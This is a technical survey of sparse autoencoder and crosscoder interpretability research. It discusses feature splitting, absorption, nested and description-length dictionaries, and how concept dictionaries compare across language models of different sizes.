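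They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text. Common concepts nearly always had an entry and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of an entry was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries, those active at least once in a large sample of text. About 65% of the entries in the widest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. To have an even chance of an entry there, a concept therefore needed to occur about once in 12 million tokens, compared with about once in a million for the narrowest dictionary. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

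A concept may be present in the model's activations even if the dictionary has no entry for it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

The frequency rule complicates comparisons between models. According to the quantization model, a larger language model keeps the common things a smaller one has learned and adds rarer ones. A wider dictionary also keeps common concepts and adds rarer ones, even when the language model is unchanged. If researchers use a wider dictionary for a larger model, they will therefore find rarer concepts whether or not the larger model learned any. It is also unclear whether the rule reflects the SAE's training data or the model's, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on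 text similar to the model's. A rare concept may lack an entry because the SAE had too few examples of it or because the model did.

### Why a sparsity penalty produces splits

The "GO AWAY" example showed that a sparsity penalty can favor an entry for angry capitals even when the model has no separate feature for them. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) work out the average over many inputs.

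Suppose that capitals and anger are two independent features, each present in 10% of inputs, so that 1% of inputs have both. A dictionary with one entry for each has 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 active entries per input on average. Now add a third entry for angry capitals, whose direction is the sum of the other two, and let the original entries respond only when their feature occurs alone. The capitals entry is then active on 9% of inputs, the anger entry on 9% and the new entry on 1%, for an average of 0.19. In general, the average falls from

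p(A) + p(B)

to

p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

and the reconstruction is equally good in both cases. The saving is positive whenever the two features ever occur together, even if they do so only by chance and the model never uses the combination. If the penalty also counts the strength of each entry, the new entry costs √2 when it is active, and the average cost falls from 0.2 to 0.194.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same effect with colored shapes. A dictionary with six entries can represent three colors and three shapes, with two entries active for each colored shape. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry at a time. Its entries are more specific, such as "blue square", but it does not divide the inputs more finely, because both dictionaries distinguish the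 same nine combinations.

### Absorption

The SAE needs a spare entry to split capitals into angry and other capitals. When one concept is a special case of another, the SAE can narrow the general entry without a spare one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of words that start with S, one of which is "short". An SAE could have one entry for S-words and one for "short", with both active on "short". It can also put the S-word direction into the "short" entry and leave the S-word entry inactive on that word, which the paper calls absorption. The S-word entry then seems to represent "starts with S", even though it misses "short".

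If S-words make up 5% of inputs, "short" makes up 0.1%, and the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, the average penalty without absorption is 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051. With absorption, the general entry is active on only 4.9% of inputs, and the "short" entry adds √2 to the penalty when it is active, so the average is 0.049 + 0.0014 = 0.0504. Absorption lowers the penalty only slightly, but the dictionary has two entries and reconstructs the activations perfectly either way.

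Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the entry for the more general feature stopped responding when both were present, and the entry for the more specific feature represented the directions of both.

They also found absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. In one dictionary with about 16,000 entries, an entry for S-words had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". Another entry did, and removing it made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. Removing that entry except for the part that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, as found by a probe, had no significant effect on the answer. The model had represented the first letter of "short" like that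 of any other S-word, and the exception was only in the dictionary.

Shi and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder (SAE) they tested on language models, including hundreds that others had released. Average rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary width and sparsity. They warn that these rates depend on several hand-set thresholds, and that the tests on trained models cover only first letters.

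Some of the splits that Chanin and colleagues found were harmless. One dictionary had separate entries for words beginning with lower-case "l" and with capital "L", a distinction most people would recognize. To detect such splits, they trained sparse probes on dictionary entries instead of neurons. A probe for "starts with L" improved sharply when it could use two entries instead of one, whereas a probe for "starts with N" did not.

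Absorption is a greater concern for concepts such as deception. An entry that responds to most false statements could stay inactive on one kind, and a reader could not tell this from its strongest examples. Someone comparing two dictionaries might also conclude that the model does not treat statements of that kind as false.

### How much of a wider dictionary is new

Splitting, recombination and absorption all rearrange information that a narrower dictionary already had, while the earthquake entries seem to add new information. Leask and colleagues measured how common each case is by "stitching" dictionaries together. They added an entry from a wider dictionary to a narrower one trained on the same activations and checked whether the reconstruction improved. If it improves, the entry carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the narrower dictionary already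 represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Leask and colleagues did this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. The result depended on the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the new entry and its closest match in the narrower dictionary. Entries with a similarity below about 0.7, which they call novel, usually improved the reconstruction. Entries above 0.7, which they call reconstruction entries, usually made it worse. One novel entry responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, responded to words like "suggest" and "note".

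*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same experiments, put the novel share at about 35%, often quoted as "a third". This is a share of all entries in the wider dictionary, not of the entries added. If a dictionary doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 entries, 700 of the 2,000 are novel, and the other 1,300 cover roughly what the original 1,000 did. On this measure, most of the growth covers things the narrower dictionary missed, and splitting accounts for the smaller part.

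In the comparison between 768 and 1,536 entries, the novel share was somewhat higher, at 43%:

| Entries in the wider dictionary | Error fell when added | Error rose when added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Adding all 657 novel entries to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the threshold separating novel from reconstruction entries is rough. About a third of the reconstruction entries also reduced the error, so they seem to carry some new information too. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, the best threshold was 0.4 instead of 0.7. Changing the training run makes less difference than changing the width. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of entries had a close match.

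Some reconstruction entries resembled several entries in the narrower dictionary, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's entries resembled those of ordinary dictionaries of similar width.

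However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein entry presumably contains something beyond scientists, fame and Germany, since a model needs to tell Einstein from other famous German physicists. Shi and colleagues also point out that the test uses only the directions in the dictionary, and does not check when the parts are active or what they do in the model. The test is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain many entries that are nearly combinations of other directions, but weak evidence that the model has no separate feature for Einstein.

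### Dictionaries that keep their general entries

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their largest has 65,536 entries. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Training minimizes the sum of the five errors:

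‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the copy made from the first 2,048 entries, and x̂₅ is the copy made from all of them.

This discourages absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 entries had one entry for words that refer to girls and women, including names. In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own entry. In a nested dictionary, the general entry would come early and the one for "Lily" later. If the general entry stayed inactive on "Lily", the copies that don't include the later entry would lose the information that Lily is a girl, and their errors would rise.

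On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared nested dictionaries with ordinary ones that had the same average number of active entries, 40 per token:

| | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The model and its activations were the same in both columns, so the large drop in absorption shows that most of the holes came from the objective and not from the model. The drop does not show that the model itself has a hierarchy of concepts. As Shi and colleagues observe, the nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary is not evidence of one in the model.

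### Description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues replace the sparsity penalty with a measure from information theory. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. With N entries, of which L are active on a token, an upper estimate is

L × (B + log₂ N)

where B is the number of bits for the strength of one entry. The term log₂ N is the cost of naming an active entry, and it grows with dictionary width. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, with 65 active per token. With 7 bits per strength, that comes to about 1,400 bits per token, compared with about 5,400 for sending the activations directly. An absurdly wide dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one active entry. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming that entry would take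 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,000 bits. Description length therefore sets a limit on splitting, which sparsity alone does not.

For two features that are either present or absent, the cost of each entry is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to report whether it is active. In the example of capitals and anger, each present in 10% of inputs, the totals are:

| Inputs with both features | Dictionary | Active entries per input | Bits per input |
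|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Capitals, anger | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | The same plus angry capitals | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | Capitals, anger | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | The same plus angry capitals | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The extra entry improves sparsity in both cases. It shortens the description only when capitals and anger occur together clearly more often than by chance. With these numbers, the threshold lies between 2% and 3% of inputs having both, compared with 1% by chance.

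Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with equal error, the sparsest and widest had entries that looked like whole digits, and the densest had entries that looked like small fragments. The one with the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. The result is encouraging, but the problem is much simpler than language. Description length also depends only on how often features occur together. If a model represents two strongly correlated features separately and never treats their combination specially, the shortest description will still include an entry for the combination.

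### Whether the number of features levels off

If a wider dictionary always found more features, the number of features in a model would depend on the dictionary's size, as the measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) draw this comparison in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and test whether it holds in small networks with 64 neurons. The networks learned three tasks, each of which was to report whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. Tasks this simple limit how many meaningful features there can be.

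They did not simply count entries. They calculated each entry's share p of the total activation and then the effective number of features:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

F is 4 when four entries have equal shares, but about 1.2 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons, or from 32 to 1,024 entries. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range. They attribute this rise to the SAE splitting single features into arbitrary pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features almost entirely.

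The sparsity penalty can encourage splitting because it favors one specific entry over two general ones. But it also discourages an extra entry that would improve accuracy only slightly. The second effect seems to have been stronger in this experiment, which would explain why the stronger penalty stopped splitting.

The result shows that a count can be stable, but it is hard to apply to a language model. In the toy task, the researchers could recognize a penalty that was too weak because they knew roughly how many features to expect, but nobody knows the right number for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-2. The effective number also gives little weight to rare entries, so it can level off while a dictionary continues to add them. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not relying on absolute counts.

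### When splitting is the best solution

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) takes a more general approach, asking which dictionaries can be optimal for the usual objective of reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, without assuming anything about how the data arose. He shows that an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another one is. For example, it cannot have entries for both dogs and Labradors, because every Labrador is a dog. It will either have separate entries for the breeds, which is splitting, or an entry for Labradors and one for all other dogs, which is absorption. Absorption is therefore a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories contains everything the others leave out.

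Dorrell tested this on about 3,700 entries from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. On text like the SAE's training data, he found none among their 14 million pairs that the theory rules out. He did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, an entry that responded to French loanwords in English text was active throughout French Wikipedia, including whenever a certain grammatical entry was active.

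His theory also describes what happens as the dictionary grows without limit. Whenever an input activates two entries with different directions, replacing them with a single entry along their sum reduces the sparsity penalty, as it did for "GO AWAY". With enough entries, the best dictionary therefore has one entry for each distinct direction in the data, measured from a central point, and in the extreme one entry per input. Splitting stops only when the error on every input is below a limit set by the sparsity penalty, because another entry would then add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. This would explain why Bereska and colleagues saw a plateau with a strong penalty and continued growth with a weak one.

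If Dorrell is right, the ideal set of features that Bricken and colleagues hoped for does not exist in general, because the final set depends on the data and the penalty as well as the model. The theory covers only an idealized dictionary that can choose the best feature strengths for every input, while a real SAE has to compute them with a single layer. His conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

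Standard dictionaries are therefore unsuited to testing whether larger models replace coarse features or keep them alongside finer ones, which is one of the main questions about these models. The JavaScript neuron in Pythia and its broader neighbor for web code suggest that coarse and fine features can exist in the same layer. An SAE trained on such a layer would tend to return "JavaScript" and "other web code", so the broad feature would seem to have disappeared. For this reason, Dorrell argues that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

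### What a split must show

A split reflects a distinction the model makes if later parts of the model treat the narrower cases differently. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their general entry for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger dictionary, the entry for "the" in writing about machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and an entry for "the" in abstract algebra and topology raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

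But different effects are not enough, because combinations of features also differ in their effects. An entry for "blue square" affects the output differently from one for "red circle", even if the model represents only colors and shapes. Likewise, a prediction of "dataset" after "the" could result from one feature that predicts a noun and another that predicts machine learning vocabulary. A finer entry needs to have effects that the coarser entries don't explain. If the direction for angry capitals is exactly the sum of the directions for capitals and anger, replacing the combined entry with the two separate ones leaves the activations unchanged, and no experiment on the model can distinguish the two dictionaries. A later layer might still respond specifically to the combination, but then the model makes the distinction in that layer.

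The experiment on "short" suggests a way to test this. Chanin and colleagues removed the general direction from a specific entry and checked whether the remainder still affected the answer. A researcher could do the same with the eleven entries for San Francisco by removing the original entry's direction from each. If the remainders still change the model's predictions, each differently, and other coarse entries cannot account for the changes, the model probably distinguishes the eleven cases. If the remainders have no effect, the split is an artifact of the dictionary.

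By this standard, the entry for base64 that encodes readable text is a better candidate than the one for digits, which might be a combination of "base64" and "digit". No obvious pair of coarser concepts combines to give the readable-text entry. At the other extreme, Shi and colleagues describe a split in GPT-2 small that spreads one simple fact about a sentence, the order in which two names appear, over at least ten entries. These respond to small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognizable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the entries have different effects.

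Even a split that passes the test shows only that one model represents the distinction. A smaller model might represent it too, and its dictionary might have been too small to reveal it.

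## Feature dictionaries compared across models of different sizes

To find out whether a larger model makes distinctions that a smaller one doesn't, researchers need dictionaries for both models and a way to compare them. They can't match entries by number, because entry 500 in one dictionary is unrelated to entry 500 in another. One solution is to count the active entries that two texts share within each model, which doesn't require matching entries across dictionaries. If the small model groups two sentences together and the larger one separates them, the sentences should share more active entries in the small model.

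### Serbian in two scripts

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) applied this idea to Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting between the two only replaces letters, so a sentence has the same meaning in both, but the tokenizer turns the two versions into entirely different tokens.

Karne assembled 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne tested Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. This collection covers all five sizes, so researchers can compare the models without training their own dictionaries. Karne chose dictionaries of 65,536 entries with medium sparsity for three or four layers of each model, and recorded which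 entries had a strength above 0.1 on the last token of each sentence.

The overlap between two sentences is their Jaccard similarity:

J = entries active on both / entries active on at least one

Suppose that each version of a sentence activates 60 entries. If 40 of them are the same, another 20 are active only on the Latin version and 20 only on the Cyrillic one, so J = 40/80 = 0.50. If 47 are the same, J = 47/73 = 0.64. These are close to the actual averages for the smallest and the largest model:

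| Pair of sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Serbian original and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Original and paraphrase, Serbian in Latin script | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
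| Unrelated, Serbian in Latin script | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Original and paraphrase, English | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated, English | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Splitting does not easily explain the first row. If each active feature in the small model were replaced by one narrower feature in the large model, the two versions of a sentence, one in each script, could lose shared features but not gain any. But the overlap between scripts rose with every step in size. The larger models seem to have merged features that the smaller ones tie to one script, while separating sentences with different content, which is closer to reorganization than to splitting. Another possible explanation is that the smallest model hardly understands Serbian and activates much the same features for any Serbian sentence.

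### Two readings of the paraphrase result

Karne suggests that paraphrases overlap less in larger models because these models' finer features pick up small differences that smaller models miss. Karne calls the decrease slight, but it is between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on language and script. The overlap between scripts rose by about as much.

The main problem with this reading is that the overlap between unrelated sentences also fell, in English by 0.16, compared with 0.15 for paraphrases. Some entries probably respond to the end of nearly any sentence, which raises the overlap of every pair. If larger models have fewer such entries, paraphrases will overlap less even if the models' other features are no finer.

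A rough correction is possible. If two sentences activate equally many entries, the fraction they have in common is 2J/(1 + J). In the smallest model, English paraphrases have 77% of their entries in common and unrelated sentences have 52%. Of the 48% that unrelated sentences don't have in common, paraphrases therefore have 25 points in common, or 53%. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

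| Entries in common, beyond those of unrelated sentences | 270M | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrases | 53% | 48% |
| Serbian paraphrases, Latin script | 25% | 48% |
| Serbian paraphrases, Cyrillic script | 38% | 49% |
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 19% | 67% |

After the correction, the decrease in English is small, and the Serbian paraphrases are more alike in the larger model than in the smaller one. The calculation uses averages and assumes equal numbers of active entries, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But most of the apparent evidence for finer features disappears, and the evidence for merging across scripts becomes stronger.

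Even a real decrease in overlap could occur without splitting, if a larger model kept all its coarse features and added new ones for particular words. If two paraphrases activate the same 40 entries in a small model, and a larger model adds 10 entries specific to each, the overlap falls from 1 to 40/60, or 0.67, although no feature has split. Karne proposes something similar to explain why the overlap in the second row of the first table barely changes with size. Larger models may recognize the same content across scripts more reliably but also respond more to exact wording, so that the two effects cancel.

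To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to find two entries in the 27-billion-parameter model that each respond to only one of two paraphrases, then check whether a single entry in a smaller model responds to both paraphrases. Karne counted active entries without examining what they respond to.

The sample also has only 30 sets of sentences, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise. English paraphrases overlap slightly more in the model with 12 billion parameters than in the one with 4 billion. The larger trends are clearer, but they come from one model family and were measured only on the last token. If the sentences end in a full stop, that token is the same in all of them, which could account for much of the overlap between unrelated sentences.

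### Equal dictionaries on unequal models

Karne gave every model the same number of dictionary entries, but larger models have more activations per token. The Pythia models, for example, have 128 activations per token at 14 million parameters and 5,120 at 12 billion, so a dictionary of 65,536 entries would have 512 entries per activation for the smallest model and about 13 for the largest.

Dictionaries of equal width tend to make the larger model look coarser than it is, so they probably don't explain the decrease in paraphrase overlap. They could explain part of the increase in overlap between scripts if the larger models' dictionaries lack entries for rare, script-specific features. But coarser dictionaries should also have increased the overlap between unrelated sentences, and that overlap fell by half.

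Some researchers scale the dictionary with the model instead. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, uses dictionaries with twice as many entries as the model has activations. This scaling can make the larger model's concepts look finer than they are. Repeating the Serbian experiment with several dictionary sizes would show which trends depend on dictionary size.

The number of active entries can also distort the overlap. If two texts each activate a random fraction q of the dictionary, their expected overlap is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.005 when q is 1% and 0.23 when q is 38%. The blog post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared existing SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B. A text activated about 1% of the entries for GPT-2 and between 7% and 38% for Gemma. For different versions of the same content, the 20 most active entries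 overlapped by 19% in GPT-2 and by 60% in Gemma. The author attributes the higher overlap in Gemma, which might otherwise suggest a coarser grouping in the larger model, to the denser activations.

Chance overlap was probably negligible in Karne's results, since it would be below 0.001 with 60 active entries out of 65,536. The number of active entries can still affect the measured overlap, because a less sparse dictionary adds weakly active entries, which may overlap more or less often than the strong ones. Karne used the same sparsity setting for every model but did not report how many entries were active in each.

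### Pairing entries in Gemma 2 2B and 9B

A more direct method pairs up the entries of two dictionaries. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, did this for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using existing SAEs. They ran both models on the same text and paired the two entries whose activations correlated most strongly, then the best pair among the remaining entries, and so on. They then compared the two sets of paired entries with two measures:

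- SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set to its main components and measures how strongly linear combinations of the two sets of components correlate.
- RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures how dissimilar every entry is to every other entry in the same model, and then correlates these dissimilarities between the two models.

The two models were most similar in their middle layers. SVCCA similarity reached 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, while random pairings mostly scored below 0.02. Early layers scored about 0.35. RSA scores followed the same pattern but never exceeded 0.22.

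Son and colleagues conclude that the two models have strongly aligned features. Their SVCCA scores are far above chance and support this for the broad structure. But SVCCA is a lenient test because it discards the minor components and can stretch the others to fit. An RSA score of 0.22 means that entries close together in the smaller model are only slightly more likely to be close together in the larger one. The models could therefore share the main dimensions along which texts differ and still divide individual concepts quite differently.

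One-to-one pairing also misses splitting, as it did for neurons. Son and colleagues tried a looser rule that let several entries of the smaller model share a partner in the larger one. SVCCA scores fell slightly, to a maximum of 0.69. This rule allows for merged features, but to allow for splitting, it would have to let several entries of the larger model share a partner in the smaller one, with each responding to part of what that partner responds to.

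Scores for small groups of entries seem less reliable. When Son and colleagues combined the entries for words about nature and people, the SVCCA score was 0.63, compared with 0.17 for random pairings. For countries and people, it was 0.03, compared with 0.13 for random pairings. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely group countries and people together in training. But it is odd for a score to fall well below that of random pairings, even if the models organize the concepts differently, so the low score may reflect the measure more than how the models represent countries.

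### A jump at 410 million parameters

The Gemma comparison covers only two sizes. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) compared ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found a sudden change. It used one dictionary for all ten models, trained on the largest model's activations at the last token of about 26,000 exam questions. The dictionary had 512 entries, and only one could be active on each question.

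A language model labeled each entry based on the questions that activated it most, with labels such as "Newton's Laws Applications". To test each label, the model used the label to predict which of ten further questions activated the entry. Sawmya and colleagues kept the labels with an F1 score above 0.9 and assigned them to nine subjects, including physics, law and history.

The smaller models have fewer activations, and their axes have no fixed relation to those of the largest model. Sawmya and colleagues therefore looked for the matrix W that minimizes

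‖XW − X₁₂‖²

X holds a smaller model's activations, with one row per question, and X₁₂ holds those of the 12-billion-parameter model. W can rotate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space but cannot stretch them. The dictionary was then applied to the rotated activations.

In models below 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% of the labeled entries were ever active. At 410 million parameters, about 95% were, and the share stayed high in all larger models. Most subjects showed this jump at the same size, though business only became stable above 1 billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model needs a minimum capacity to store these categories.

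The jump may instead mark the size at which the rotation starts to work. To check the rotation, the angles between pairs of questions in each smaller model were compared with those in the largest one. The correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, the size at which the entries became active. A dictionary trained on the largest model can miss a category in a smaller one because the category lies in a different direction.

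Allowing only one active entry per question probably makes the change look more abrupt. Each question goes to the entry with the highest score, however low that score is. If the activations are poorly aligned with the dictionary, a few entries may score highest on nearly every question and leave all the others inactive. A small model with coarse concepts would produce the same result, since it might send every physics question to one entry. The method therefore can't distinguish coarse concepts from poor alignment.

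The same dictionary also gave strange results on earlier versions of the 12-billion-parameter model, saved during training. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the share of active entries fell by 32 percentage points, and over the next 10,000 steps it rose by 56. The model's activations probably shifted relative to the dictionary, since the model is unlikely to have lost a third of its subjects and then recovered them. Sawmya and colleagues mention a reorganization of features as one possible cause.

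A dictionary trained on the 160-million-parameter model would be a better test. If it has an entry for physics, the model had the category all along. Such a dictionary could also reveal categories that the small model has and the largest one lacks, which a dictionary trained only on the largest model cannot do.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the need to match or rotate anything, because it learns a single dictionary for several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For a small and a large model, it writes the activations on the same token as

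x̂ (small) = b + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

x̂ (large) = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each entry i has one strength fᵢ, which the crosscoder computes from both models' activations. The entry also has a direction uᵢ in the small model and a direction vᵢ in the large one, and the two directions can have different numbers of dimensions. Training minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors while keeping few entries active. The models share one dictionary and have the same number of active entries, so a wider or less sparse dictionary cannot make one model's concepts look finer than the other's.

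Researchers usually classify entries by the lengths of their directions:

r = ‖v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

An entry with r near 0.5 counts as shared, and one with r near 1 counts as exclusive to the large model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that a standard crosscoder is biased toward shared entries, because a shared entry reduces the error for both models, while an exclusive one takes up the same space and reduces the error for only one. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models, crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

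The opposite error is also possible. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemma 2 2B before and after it was trained as a chatbot. A crosscoder with an ordinary sparsity penalty found 3,176 entries that seemed exclusive to the chatbot, but many of their concepts were present in both versions. The penalty can shrink an entry's direction to zero in the model where the concept is weaker. In other cases, different entries already represent the concept in that model. Both problems became rare when Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed average number of active entries.

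### Splits that look like shared features

Fixing the number of active entries creates a problem for anyone looking for splits. Suppose that the small model has one direction for capitals and the large model has three perpendicular ones, for abbreviations, code constants and shouting. All directions have length 1. At least two dictionaries reconstruct both models perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active entries per text in capitals | Value of r |
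|---|---|---|
| Three entries, each with the capitals direction in the small model and its own direction in the large one | 1 | 0.5 for all three |
| One capitals entry for the small model only, and three narrow entries for the large model only | 2 | 0 for the first, 1 for the others |

Limiting a crosscoder to a fixed number of active entries favors the first dictionary, because it leaves more entries free for other concepts. The ordinary sparsity penalty is the same for both dictionaries, since the lengths of the active directions add up to 2 in each. Every entry in the first dictionary counts as shared, so neither model appears to have exclusive features, even though one splits a concept that the other does not.

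The split is visible only in the directions of the three entries, which are the same in the small model but different in the large one. To find splits, researchers would therefore need to look for groups of shared entries that are nearly parallel in the small model but not in the large one.

Comparing an entry's direction in one model with its direction in the other is less useful, because models trained separately can store the same concept in unrelated directions. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small models of different designs from scratch and found that many supposedly shared entries had nearly perpendicular directions in the two. They conclude that the crosscoder overstates how much the models share, but perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the concepts differ.

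### Crosscoders on a small and a large model

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which a small "student" model generates answers and a "teacher" model scores each token. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 entries each, jointly on the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. In two cases, the student had 1.5 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion.

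A teacher dominated an entry if its direction made up more than half of the total length of the entry's directions, adjusted for the sizes of the models. The student's directions hardly changed during training, so a dominant teacher's direction was more than twice as long as the student's. The two larger teachers dominated only 42 and 30 entries, or about one in a thousand. These included entries for titles of works, religious texts, place names, dates of web posts and symbols in formulas. A teacher of the same size as the student dominated none. In another pair of models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the teacher dominated 19.

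The almost complete overlap in these numbers may overstate how many features models of quite different sizes share. The bias toward shared entries was even stronger than usual because the student appeared twice. An entry used by all three models reduced three errors, while one used only by the teacher reduced one. The dictionary also explained about 81% of the variance in the 1.5-billion-parameter student's activations but only about 76% in those of the 7-billion-parameter teachers, so it may have missed some features that only the teachers have. Finally, Yu and colleagues classified entries only by length, so their count leaves out features that split in the way described above.

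Jiralerspong and Bricken designed a crosscoder that reduces the bias. It reserves some entries for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero, so these entries can't become shared. On the artificial data, it found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to one model.

The new crosscoder design reserves a group of dictionary entries for features exclusive to each model. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each exclusive group made up 5% of the dictionary. Qwen's group included an entry for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only one broad entry for Party alignment. With exclusive groups of 1% or 3%, the new design found the broad entry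 but missed some of the narrower ones. How fine-grained a model's exclusive features appear therefore depends on how many entries the researcher reserves for them, just as it depends on dictionary width in an ordinary SAE.

Most of the exclusive entries did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an earlier Anthropic paper (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), reports that exclusive entries are hard to interpret and that they tend to be active on many texts and respond to several unrelated things. The number of exclusive entries is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts a larger model has added.

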